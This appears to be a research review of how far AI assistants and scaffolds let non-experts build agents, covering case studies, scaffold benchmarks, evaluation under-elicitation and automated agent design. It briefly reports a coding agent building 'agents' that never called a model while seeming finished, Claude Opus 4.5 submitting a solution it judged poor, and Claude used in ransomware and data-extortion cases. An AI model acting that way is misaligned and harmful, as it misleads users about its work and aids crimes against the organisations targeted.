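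The two comparisons differ because Anthropic rated expertise in the task at hand, so an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. This is encouraging for many non-experts in the sense used here, since they often want an agent for work they understand well. But the accountant may know nothing about testing an agent, which is also part of the task. People from other professions who choose to use a coding agent are also probably more technical than their colleagues.

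The expertise ratings may also depend partly on how well the session was going, because one sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. Novices may be less likely to run tests or save code in the way that the measure counts as evidence. Most importantly, there is no comparison group without AI, so the figures show who succeeds with Claude Code but can't show uplift.

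*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows an educator with no software background who built an app for managing school trips. She had completed an online AI course, in which she made more than 20 smaller things, and she wrote a specification before starting the app. The AI made significant mistakes, which she found by testing the app and then corrected. The paper claims this proves that non-programmers can get the apps they need without expert help. Her success shows that this is possible, but she was trained and persistent, and one case can't show how common such success is.

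In another case, help from human tutors was important alongside help from AI. *LearnAI* (2026), an account of a university tutoring programme, describes a master's student in education who felt overwhelmed when tutors talked about code. The tutors started her on a no-code tool, then gradually introduced Claude and the services needed to store and publish a program. After more than ten sessions, she had made an app for polishing emails and could combine the tools on her own.

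People can also improve on what a coding agent does alone. In *VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 13 junior students created game-like websites with an agent, and the results were better than those of agents working alone on the same task. This is evidence that users do more than pass on a request. However, students are not complete beginners, and a person can see at a glance what is wrong with a website but rarely what is wrong with an agent.

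### Where help works and where it runs out

Victor Ronin's account of his first attempt at building agents, *One Day of Experience Building Agents* (2025), shows how assistants' help varies from one stage to the next. He built a system in which one agent proposed a solution, another criticised it and a third revised it. Ronin was new to agents, but he had worked in technology for a long time, so he isn't a non-expert. A problem that took him hours to solve could stop a beginner altogether.

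Ronin began by choosing a framework, which is ready-made software for building agents. He compared four and picked CrewAI because it had a reputation for balancing structure and flexibility. He later found that it was designed for tasks that follow one after another, but he wanted two agents to pass work back and forth. An assistant can easily list the options and their reputations. To recommend the right one, it needs information about what the design will require, which a beginner may not understand well enough to mention. The advice also dates quickly. Ronin found that articles more than six to nine months old were already half out of date, and a model trained on such articles may repeat their outdated advice.

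Writing the loop was easier. CrewAI supplied the basic cycle, and a simple agent with one search tool took a few dozen lines. When the framework couldn't do what he wanted, he wrote the missing control code in Python. A current coding agent could probably write this for a beginner, though the program might look finished when it isn't. In *What If Coding Isn't the Hard Part Anymore?*, a post on the software company Progress' blog, a developer describes giving a coding agent a detailed plan for a multi-agent dashboard designer. The "agents" it built never connected to a language model. The developer found this by reading the code, which a non-programmer would have struggled to do.

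Ronin's assistant, ChatGPT, failed to help him connect the parts. CrewAI kept rejecting his requests to the model, and ChatGPT repeatedly gave him misleading advice. He found the cause, a missing prefix in the model's name, by searching the web and reading articles carefully. In this instance, the baseline resource worked better than the assistant. Products can remove some of this work. Zapier, for example, sells a service that connects assistants to more than 9,000 apps and handles the logins.

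Silent errors were harder to find. Ronin noticed that his agents still returned answers but weren't using the search tool. He pieced together the model's inputs and outputs from two logs and saw that the model often wrote a final answer and a search request in the same reply. CrewAI didn't recognise the request, so it passed the whole reply to the next agent as ordinary text. A beginner might have accepted a plausible answer without investigating further.

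An assistant can explain an error message, but a silent error produces no message to paste. Someone who relies completely on the assistant can get stuck even on visible errors. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an earlier study in which one user pasted 31 error messages in a row as prompts. In the *AgentStepper* experiment, people with little or no familiarity with agents tended to score lower when working out what an agent had done. The debugging tool tested there helped by summarising each event in a sentence and showing every change to the code. These aids could reduce the skill required, but only if the user suspects a fault and knows roughly where to look. People may also be spending less time debugging, since the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over seven months. The drop could reflect better models or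 a change in what people use them for.

The last step is to judge whether the agent works. Ronin's search agent produced a good summary on some runs and a muddle of old, irrelevant details on others, with no change to the program. A beginner would have to run the same task several times to notice this, and may not think to do so. *XAgen* (2025) reports interviews with 12 practitioners at a multinational organisation, including some without a technical background. They complained that they lacked reliable measures of performance and needed knowledge of the subject to interpret the output.

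Some non-programmers therefore have an advantage over programmers because they know the subject. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who aren't programmers but want to reproduce published AI models, presents such knowledge as the main requirement and AI as a way to lower the coding barrier. The educator who built the trips app could tell when it handled a trip wrongly. A non-programmer who builds an agent for a field they don't understand lacks both subject knowledge and programming skill, and an assistant's assurance that the agent works is poor evidence if the same assistant wrote the agent.

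### Builders that start from a description

Some systems try to do all of these steps for the user. *AutoAgent* (2025) presents a builder for people who can't program. The builder converts a plain-language request into a structured file that defines the agent, then generates a workflow and improves it through repeated trials. ChatDev 2.0 users don't write code either, but they still have to divide the task into stages and specify each agent's role, its prompts and the conditions that control the process. *ChatDev 2.0* acknowledges that the system simplifies implementation but doesn't automate design.

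*Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, developed at Meta and Harvard. Its central component is a meta-agent, an AI system that builds and improves other agents. The developer gives a high-level description of the agent they want, and the meta-agent configures the control loop, connects the tools and writes the prompts. It then tests the new agent, revises the configuration in response to failures and repeats until performance stops improving.

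For the meeting-room agent, the description might be "Book rooms for staff who ask by email, and never hold two rooms for one meeting." The meta-agent would connect the email and calendar tools and draft the instructions. If tests showed the agent booking a second room when the calendar was slow to respond, the meta-agent could change how the agent handles delays. Wong and colleagues found that tools that worked correctly often performed poorly because nobody had tuned the surrounding prompts and error handling to realistic work. A beginner would be especially likely to miss such problems, so automating the repairs could help them more than automating the code.

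Someone still has to provide the tests. Wong and colleagues refined their own software-engineering agent against a test set they call "production-grade", which a large technology company is well placed to assemble. An office manager would have to collect or invent booking requests and decide the correct result for each. If none of the requests involved a slow calendar, nothing in the tests would lead the meta-agent to fix that fault. The meta-agent could write the tests itself, but it might then overlook the same cases in the tests as in the design. The platform uses the same basic loop for every agent, so the meta-agent assembles and improves a known design rather than inventing a new one.

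Whether an agent builder supplies uplift or removes the need for it depends on the comparison. A good builder supplies a lot compared with a web search. But if non-experts are assumed to have a builder already, a chat assistant can add value only where the builder falls short, such as in working out what the agent should do or which tests it should pass.

The consultants in the GPT-4 trial lost their new abilities when they lost access to the assistant. A non-expert who builds an agent with an assistant's help still has the agent afterward, even if they couldn't build another alone. But they will need help again when a website changes or the model's provider retires a version, and without it they may be unable to repair a program they never understood.

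A ready-made agent may remove the need to build one. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* tested how 31 people new to agents used two commercial products, Operator and Manus, but did not study building agents. Bojinov (2026), in *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, registered an experiment that could show whether building them is worthwhile. It compares the quality of work done using custom agents built from local knowledge, a centrally developed agent, and Microsoft's standard Copilot. About 2,000 employees of a large company were due to take part in February 2026, but the registration gives no results. If the standard tool does as well as the custom agents, the ability to build one will matter less for ordinary office work.

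### What threat reports can show

Two cases in Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 are relevant, but neither shows a low-skilled person building an agent. In one, a low-skilled person used Claude to build ransomware and sold it. Anthropic judged that this person could not have written or repaired essential parts of the software without Claude, but the software was not an agent. In the other, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic considered this person sophisticated, and Claude Code was a ready-made agent.

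Such reports also provide no baseline. A company can read what someone asked its model, but it usually can't see what else that person tried, whose code they copied or which other assistants they used. Many questions about a basic topic suggest that the person couldn't do the work alone, but someone who could might also ask them to save time. The company doesn't know how many similar people failed, so it can't calculate a success rate.

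The selection of cases in threat reports could mislead in either direction. Unskilled people may be easier to catch, which would make them seem more common than they are. People who run a model on their own computers don't appear in the companies' records. A threat report is good evidence that a kind of misuse has happened, but much weaker evidence of how much AI contributed.

### Cost, access and safeguards

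Accidental charges, an early worry about Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, still call for precautions. Ronin once left his agents running for an hour and worried about exceeding a provider's limits. The organisers of the gene curators' workshop wrote software to enforce budgets. In the Stanford trial, each participant with AI could spend up to $100 in credit for every three and a half hours of work, though most may have spent much less.

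Access can be a problem even for people who can pay. An assistant can explain how to install a framework, but an employee may still need permission to install it. One learner in *LearnAI* was a departmental secretary whose work computer was locked down. She learned to automate tasks with the Copilot built into her office software. The gene curators had trouble getting access to agents at all, so the workshop ran on a shared online platform.

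Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid the usage limits and the provider's oversight. Ronin ran one, Google's Gemma 3 12B, on his laptop. He recalled getting some help from ChatGPT to find it among almost two million models. It failed to follow CrewAI's long instructions, which caused some of the failures described above. A better model might have fixed this, but he doubted it would solve the underlying problem, because errors still accumulate over many steps. A small local model gives a beginner more freedom but more faults to diagnose, and larger open-weight models need expensive hardware or a rented computer.

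Providers can refuse to help build an agent with a harmful purpose, but most of the work looks the same whatever the purpose. The same loop could run an agent that books meeting rooms or one that sends fraudulent messages. Someone who asks why a tool call returns text instead of running reveals almost nothing about their goal, and a provider that refused such questions would turn away nearly every ordinary developer. The purpose is more likely to show in the agent's instructions, its tools and the people or systems it will deal with, all of which a user can add after the assistant has finished.

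A coding agent usually gives its provider more information about the user than a chat assistant does, because it works with the project's files. Even so, when Anthropic used a model to infer people's occupations from whole Claude Code sessions, including file names and project documents, the model could infer one in only about 70% of sessions. Intent is harder to infer than occupation, especially when the user has a reason to hide it.

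## How much does the design of a scaffold add to what a model can do?

The design of a scaffold can add anywhere from almost nothing to more than 35 percentage points to a model's success rate. In recent comparisons, the largest gains came from replacing a scaffold that limited the model, and a non-expert could often get the better scaffold ready-made.

Design advice can help only as much as a better scaffold would. Suppose, for illustration, that someone's meeting-room agent runs on a simple loop and books the right room in 70% of tests. If the best scaffold an expert could write for the same model would succeed 75% of the time, perfect design advice could add only five percentage points, compared with 25 if the expert's scaffold would succeed 95% of the time. People whose loop works badly have more to gain, since advice could first bring them up to the level of a sound simple one. Any estimate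 of this limit is provisional, because researchers can only test scaffolds that someone has already built.

### METR's experiment of 2024

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measured this gap in 2024 on models that are now long out of date. It wanted to know how much more capable, and so how much more dangerous, a model could become if someone made a modest effort to improve it after an evaluation. METR built agents on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and tested them on 195 tasks it had not used during development, including programming puzzles, server repairs and questions that required web searches.

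METR wrote four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The first could only run system commands and Python code. The second used OpenAI's own format for calling tools, and the third added tools for browsing, editing files and reading images. The fourth also generated eight possible actions at each step and took the one that a second model rated highest. METR had trained that model on 8,947 human ratings.

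| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before OpenAI's post-training, basic scaffold | 5% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, most elaborate scaffold | 38% |

OpenAI's post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, added about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's work on the scaffold added only eight points, which was not statistically significant. That gain included the effects of training the rating model and using much more computation, as well as the scaffold's design.

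METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. But METR had tried only a limited set of techniques and lacked full access to OpenAI's model. It also thought the model might have more room to improve on dangerous tasks, since OpenAI had probably optimised less for them.

The experiment also included two outside agents: the August 2023 release of Auto-GPT and a version of ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. Adapting them to METR's system may have hurt their performance, but METR took the result as a sign that small differences in prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident. A beginner who downloaded Auto-GPT, the most famous agent program of 2023,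 might therefore have done better with a simple scaffold of a dozen lines of code.

### Five scaffolds on one model

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference among five leading open-source coding agents that all used GPT-4o. Each tried to fix the same 300 software faults from SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold fixed 147, and the other four fixed between 102 and 119 each. Of the 300 faults, 184 were fixed by at least one scaffold, but only 52 by all five.

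Experts had designed all five scaffolds, yet the best succeeded on 49% of the faults and the worst on 34%. Choosing the best over the worst would gain a non-expert 15 percentage points without designing anything. Advice on which scaffold to use would therefore help a non-expert more than advice on how to write one.

Hao and colleagues put more weight on the small overlap. The best scaffold missed 37 faults that the same model fixed in another scaffold, so they argue that some of the model's apparent limits come from the scaffold. They think each scaffold leads the model to inspect different files and run different checks, and so to find different solutions.

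This is plausible, but chance could also produce a small overlap. A model's output varies from run to run, so five runs of a single scaffold would fix different faults too. If an agent has an even chance of fixing a fault, at least one of five attempts will succeed 97% of the time, but all five will succeed only 3% of the time. Repeated runs of the best scaffold would show how many of the 37 faults it missed by chance. Even if design explains most of those misses, a user would still have to know which scaffold to use for each fault.

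The main experiments in *ReCreate* suggest that some well-known design ideas make little difference. Three general methods ask the model to reason step by step, to consider the underlying principle first, or to criticise and revise its answer. With GPT-5 mini, their average scores across 13 sets of tasks were all between 59.3% and 60.1%. Fixing a specific problem can help more. Coding agents often saved their changes in a way that left the submitted solution empty, and adding a check before submission raised one agent's pass rate by over 2%.

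### General, specialised and commercial scaffolds

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared a general-purpose scaffold with scaffolds made for particular tasks. On CORE-Bench Hard, which requires an agent to reproduce published research results from the original code and data, a specialised scaffold called CORE-Agent was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a small version of SWE-bench, the specialised scaffold was more accurate in 11 of 12. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons. These counts don't measure how much specialised design helped, but the paper calls the general scaffold's loss of accuracy substantial.

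The best scaffold also depended on the model. On a benchmark of web tasks, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models with one called SeeAct. An assistant that recommends a scaffold without asking which model the user has could therefore give bad advice.

In December 2025, the leaderboard's team published a surprising sequel, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had told the team that Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, did far better on the benchmark than CORE-Agent. The team checked his results and reported these scores, which predate its correction of several grading errors:

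| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% | nearly −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

Judged by CORE-Agent scores alone, Opus 4.5 would have seemed worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.1. The team was unsure what caused the change. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

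If tuning is the cause, a model's developer has an advantage that outside designers can't match, and a beginner should generally start with the developer's own scaffold. If old instructions are the cause, design advice can become harmful as models improve, so outdated advice from an assistant would be a more serious problem.

However, Claude Code does not beat every alternative. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether commercial scaffolds outperform the simpler ones METR uses by default. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. In Triframe, copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them before the agent takes one.

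METR then resampled its data many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, practically a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was probably no better and may have been slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The commercial scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage because people normally use them interactively, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway. METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, the units of text that models process, and the result barely changed. METR acknowledged that its versions of the two products were somewhat rough, and that a GPT-5 variant made for Codex might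 do better.

Switching to Claude Code thus raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points on CORE-Bench but not at all in METR's comparison. The two comparisons used different tasks and different baselines. METR's baseline was a bare loop, while the leaderboard team's was a scaffold containing instructions that had worked for earlier models. One possible explanation is that a sound simple loop already lets Opus 4.5 do most of what it can, while a badly matched scaffold keeps it well below that level. Running Opus 4.5 with plain ReAct on CORE-Bench would test this explanation.

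### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A single feature of a scaffold can greatly change how well a model performs, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

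The scaffolds differ in what the model keeps from one request to the next. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The other scaffold, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and, like Codex, compacts long conversations.

Suppose Astra works out on its twelfth move that a switch rotates a bridge. In the standard harness, if it leaves this out of its notes, it may have to work it out again from the screen. With the adapter, its earlier reasoning is still available. The adapter can make a large difference without containing any rules or strategies for the game.

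The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting. ARC Prize's full results allow a comparison at each setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
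| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. When both scaffolds solved the same game at the same setting, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. The technology news site TNW noted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

In this case, design knowledge helped a great deal and wasn't difficult to apply. OpenAI had already built the features, so a user only needed to know they existed and turn them on. An up-to-date assistant could explain this in a few sentences. A beginner who didn't know to ask would have an agent that ran without errors but played worse.

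Comparing scores from different scaffolds can also make a new model look like a bigger advance than it is. According to TNW, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement and is due to the model rather than the scaffold.

### Whether design matters less as models improve

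There is a good argument that stronger models need less design, because they can create useful procedures for themselves. In another test, ARC Prize gave Astra a workspace where it could run its own code. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrol movements. A designer might have had to supply these tools to an earlier model. METR's finding that Claude Code and a bare loop performed about equally also fits the argument.

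*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, found that the choice of scaffold changed a model's pass rate by at most eight percentage points, and only the largest difference between two scaffolds was clearly more than noise. But the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Two home-made agents could therefore succeed equally often while one costs far more to run.

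*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the argument directly, and the results contradict its simplest form. Before the test, Starace predicted that the gap between the best and worst scaffold would be smaller for more capable models. Five models answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model was run with ReAct, with a scaffold that had separate planning, acting and reviewing roles, and with a scaffold that wrote a complete plan before acting.

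On the easier questions, the gap was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable Claude model tested, but only 4 for GPT-5.5. There was no such pattern on the harder questions, where the gap was 20 points for Haiku, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. When Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect, the gap for Opus rose to 28 points, the largest in the study.

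That figure probably overstates the effect of design. The ReAct agent had a web browser while the other two had a search tool, so the comparison mixes the structure of the scaffold with the quality of its tools. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have made the planning scaffolds more useful. Some gap between the best and worst of three scores would also appear by chance. The study is still good evidence that scaffolds don't steadily become less important as models improve, since these problems don't explain why the gap would be larger for a stronger model.

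In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) examined whether a specialised scaffold still helps current models. He built a general agent on Codex and used the same code and prompts for ARC-AGI-3, a set of mazes and a benchmark of command-line tasks. He then compared this agent with one made specifically for the ARC-AGI-3 games. The specialised agent received no extra rules or solutions, but its scaffold sorted observations by level and attempt, controlled when to restart, and required a written account of how the game worked. The last column below shows how much of the gap between the general agent's ARC-AGI-3 score and 100% the specialised agent closed.

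| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Specialised agent | Gap in points | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 53.2% | 25.6 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 71.1% | 20.7 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 92.2% | 21.4 | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 97.9% | 8.3 | 79% |

As the model improved, the specialised scaffold removed a larger share of the shortfall from a perfect score. The gap in points was smallest for the strongest configuration, but an agent that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that design is becoming less important. Someone who wants an agent to get most tasks right could reasonably ignore the last eight points, but they could matter a lot to someone who can't tolerate failures.

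More computation could explain some of the specialised agent's advantage. By Rodionov's measure, the specialised agent's token cost was nearly seven times the general agent's with GPT-5.5 at high effort, and 1.7 times with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. He didn't compare the agents at equal cost, so his experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from a better procedure and how much from a larger budget.

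Rodionov also found gains from very small changes. The general agent was originally told to keep working until the task was complete. He replaced this with an instruction to stop and report any problem or uncertainty. When the agent stopped, a script reminded it of its goal and told it to continue. This change raised the ARC-AGI-3 score in all four configurations, by 1.4 to 7.3 points, and improved the maze score in seven of eight comparisons. Results on command-line tasks were mixed.

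Another change was to use a script to restart lost games. The agent already had written instructions about when to restart, yet adding the script closed between 34% and 60% of the remaining gap to the specialised agent. A beginner could make either change in minutes, but finding out that they help took repeated tests on many games.

The comparisons support a narrower claim, that adding roles and planning stages to a loop that already works often gains little when a strong model does ordinary tasks. Design still matters when a scaffold discards information the model needs, when its instructions suit a different model, or when a long, unusual task benefits from a specialised procedure. A non-expert can often avoid the first two problems by using the developer's current scaffold and settings. Long, unusual tasks require design work, and skilled advice could help most there.

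### What evaluators can miss

An evaluator who tests a model in a weak scaffold will underestimate what users could later get from it in a better one. Researchers call this failure "under-elicitation", from "elicitation", the effort to bring out a model's full ability.

Evaluators can allow for this by adding a safety margin to the measured score, and METR ran its 2024 experiment to estimate such a margin. But a margin estimated from one model and one set of tasks may be far too small for another. If an evaluator had measured Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench with CORE-Agent and added METR's eight points, they would have allowed for a score of 50%. With Claude Code, which anyone could already install, the model reached 78% under the same grading.

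Evaluators put varying effort into scaffolds, even within a single study. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main time-horizon study and did less for the others. METR describes the resulting numbers as reasonable lower bounds. Starace also cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a set of software repairs with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort.

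Testing several scaffolds, including the developer's own, would reduce the problem, but it is expensive. The 21,730 runs in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost about $40,000, and Kapoor and colleagues left out one model on one benchmark because they expected that test to add about $20,000. A single simple scaffold is also useful because it lets evaluators compare models under the same conditions. ARC Prize now plans to publish clearly labelled scores from both its standard harness and the providers' adapters. The higher score is more relevant to judging risk if users can get the scaffold that produced it.

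Scaffolds can also make a model look better than it is. Kapoor and colleagues found that an agent supplied with TAU-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, had test examples in its prompt, so they discarded its results. Grading can distort comparisons too. Opus 4.5's score with the same scaffold, Claude Code, rose from 78% to 95% after the leaderboard's team corrected grading errors and removed an impossible task.

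An evaluator who wants to know what a non-expert could achieve should test the scaffolds that a non-expert could get. These include a simple loop, the developer's ready-made agent and whatever an assistant or another AI system writes on request. A specialised scaffold that an expert spent weeks tuning shows what the model can do when an expert sets it up. A non-expert would reach the same score only if someone published the scaffold or an assistant could reproduce it.

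## How well do current systems design and improve agents themselves?

Current systems can improve an existing agent's scaffold with little human involvement, provided that a program can grade the agent's work. In studies from 2026, success rates on tasks that weren't used to improve the agent changed by anything from a loss of about five percentage points, for a system meant to cut costs, to a gain of ten. The improvement doesn't always repay the cost of finding it, and a person still has to supply the goal, the tests, the starting code and the money. Most of the evidence is about improving a design against a measure, and researchers, not beginners, ran the systems.

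### The shared algorithm

Many of these systems adapt an algorithm called Meta Agent Search, which comes from Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. Earlier systems had mostly searched for better prompts. Hu and colleagues instead had a meta-agent write scaffolds in code, which in theory lets it produce any design that a programmer could. The search works like this:

```
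archive = starting designs and their scores
repeat for a set number of rounds:
    examples = choose(archive)               # earlier designs to read
    design = meta_agent(examples)            # writes a new scaffold in code
    design = repair(design)                  # fixes errors that stop it running
    score = test(design, training_tasks)
    add design and score to archive
return the design with the best score
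```

Suppose the archive starts with the simple meeting-room loop, which books the right room for 70% of the training requests. The meta-agent reads the loop's code and score and writes a version that checks the calendar again just before booking. The program runs this version on the same requests and records a score of 76%. In the next round, the meta-agent can read both designs, keep the extra check and change something else. Low-scoring designs also stay in the archive, because a failed scaffold may contain a useful part.

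In Hu and colleagues' version, the meta-agent described its idea in words, wrote the code and then reviewed the design twice to check that it was novel. If the code failed during testing, the meta-agent could try to repair it up to five times. The researchers had already written a framework of under 100 lines that handled calls to the model, so the meta-agent only had to write one function that took a task and returned an answer.

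GPT-4, the meta-agent, designed agents that ran on GPT-3.5. After 30 rounds on each subject, Hu and colleagues compared the resulting agents with seven hand-designed ones and with a system that improves only prompts. The search did not use any of the test questions.

| Test | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt improvement only | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
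| Maths | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| Questions on many subjects | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The gains in reading and maths are large, but the margins of error overlap in the last two rows. Hu and colleagues suggest that the gains were smaller there because GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of the questions. The maths designs also worked on other problems. The best scored 69.5% on GSM8K, a separate set of maths questions, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent.

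The search also seemed to build on its own discoveries. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the best design used several kinds of feedback to refine its answers. The ideas behind this mechanism had appeared separately in rounds 5, 11 and 12 before a later design combined them. The best design solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, compared with 8% for the best hand-designed agent. But Hu and colleagues picked the top designs by their scores on those same puzzles, so 13.7% is probably a little too high.

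All of these agents answered single questions. Unlike an agent that books rooms or repairs software, none had to act over many steps in a changing environment.

### Whether the meta-agent learns from its earlier designs

If the meta-agent learns from the archive, reading more of its earlier designs should help it write better ones. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested this with a similar set-up, using GPT-4o as the meta-agent and GPT-3.5 inside the agents. Each search started from seven published designs and ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers repeated every search three times.

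They compared three ways of choosing what the meta-agent reads. In cumulative search, which is Hu and colleagues' method, it reads every design so far. In parallel search, it reads only the seven starting designs, so new designs don't build on one another. In evolutionary search, it reads the seven best-scoring designs so far. The table shows how the best design from each search did on held-out questions.

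| Test | Best starting design | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Maths | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| Questions on many subjects | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Cumulative search did worse than parallel search on all four tests, so showing the meta-agent its whole record seems to have done more harm than good. This is possibly because the archive fills up with weak designs that the meta-agent then imitates, but El and colleagues didn't test the cause.

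El and colleagues conclude that evolutionary search makes better use of earlier designs. On the training questions, its 15 best designs averaged 53.1%, compared with 51.2% for parallel search and 44.0% for cumulative search. But parallel search did slightly better on average on the held-out questions. Some scores also varied by several points between runs, and three runs are too few to separate methods this close together. So it is unclear whether the meta-agent learned anything from its own designs that it couldn't have got from seven published ones and repeated attempts.

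El and colleagues recorded which training questions each design got right and found that the designs tended to succeed on the same ones. Thirty designs could be useful together if they were good at different questions, because a program could then send each question to the design most likely to answer it. Evolutionary search, which keeps copying from the best designs so far, produced more similar designs than parallel search. This measure of similarity makes successful designs look alike, since two designs that get most questions right must overlap, but a different measure showed similar trends.

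For each method, about 94% to 96% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 90 designs from its three searches. This doesn't show that the designs complemented each other, because 90 independent guesses would include the right answer to practically every four-option question. On the science test, which has four options per question, all 90 designs got the same 6% to 8% of questions wrong, so many of them must have made the same mistakes.

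### When automatic design pays for itself

A search costs money before anyone uses the result, and the agent it produces may also cost more to run. El and colleagues add the two costs. If the search has a fixed cost *F*, which includes the meta-agent's work and all the testing, and each use of the new agent costs *c*₁, then the total cost after *n* uses is *F* + *nc*₁. A published design has no search cost, so its total is *nc*₀, where *c*₀ is its cost per use.

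The new agent should also get more answers right, so the fair comparison is the cost of each correct answer. If *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the shares of answers that the published agent and the new agent get right, the two costs are equal when

*n* = *F* / (*c*₀ × *a*₁/*a*₀ − *c*₁)

The part in brackets is the saving from each use. It equals the cost of getting as many right answers from the published agent as the new agent gives in one use, minus the cost of that use. If the saving is zero or negative, the search never recovers its cost, however often people use the new agent.

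In an invented example, a published meeting-room agent handles 60% of requests correctly at 0.60 cents per use, and a $6 search finds an agent that handles 66% correctly at 0.62 cents per use. To get as many correct results, the published agent would have to be used 1.1 times as often, which would cost 0.66 cents for each use of the new agent. The new agent therefore saves 0.04 cents per use, and the search breaks even after 15,000 uses.

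| Requests | Published agent, cost per correct booking | New agent, cost per correct booking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1.00 cent | 1.55 cents |
| 15,000 | 1.00 cent | 1.00 cent |
| 150,000 | 1.00 cent | 0.95 cents |

An office that books 20 rooms a day would take 750 working days, or about three years, to recover its $6. If the new agent cost 0.66 cents per request instead of 0.62, the office would never recover the money.

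In El and colleagues' experiments, the new agent broke even only with parallel search, and only on the reading comprehension and multi-subject tests, after about 15,000 questions on each. A higher score isn't enough if the agent costs too much more to run. In maths, parallel search raised the score from 38.4% to 51.8%, or about 35% more correct answers for the same number of questions. Each correct answer still cost more than before, so the new agent must have cost at least 35% more to run.

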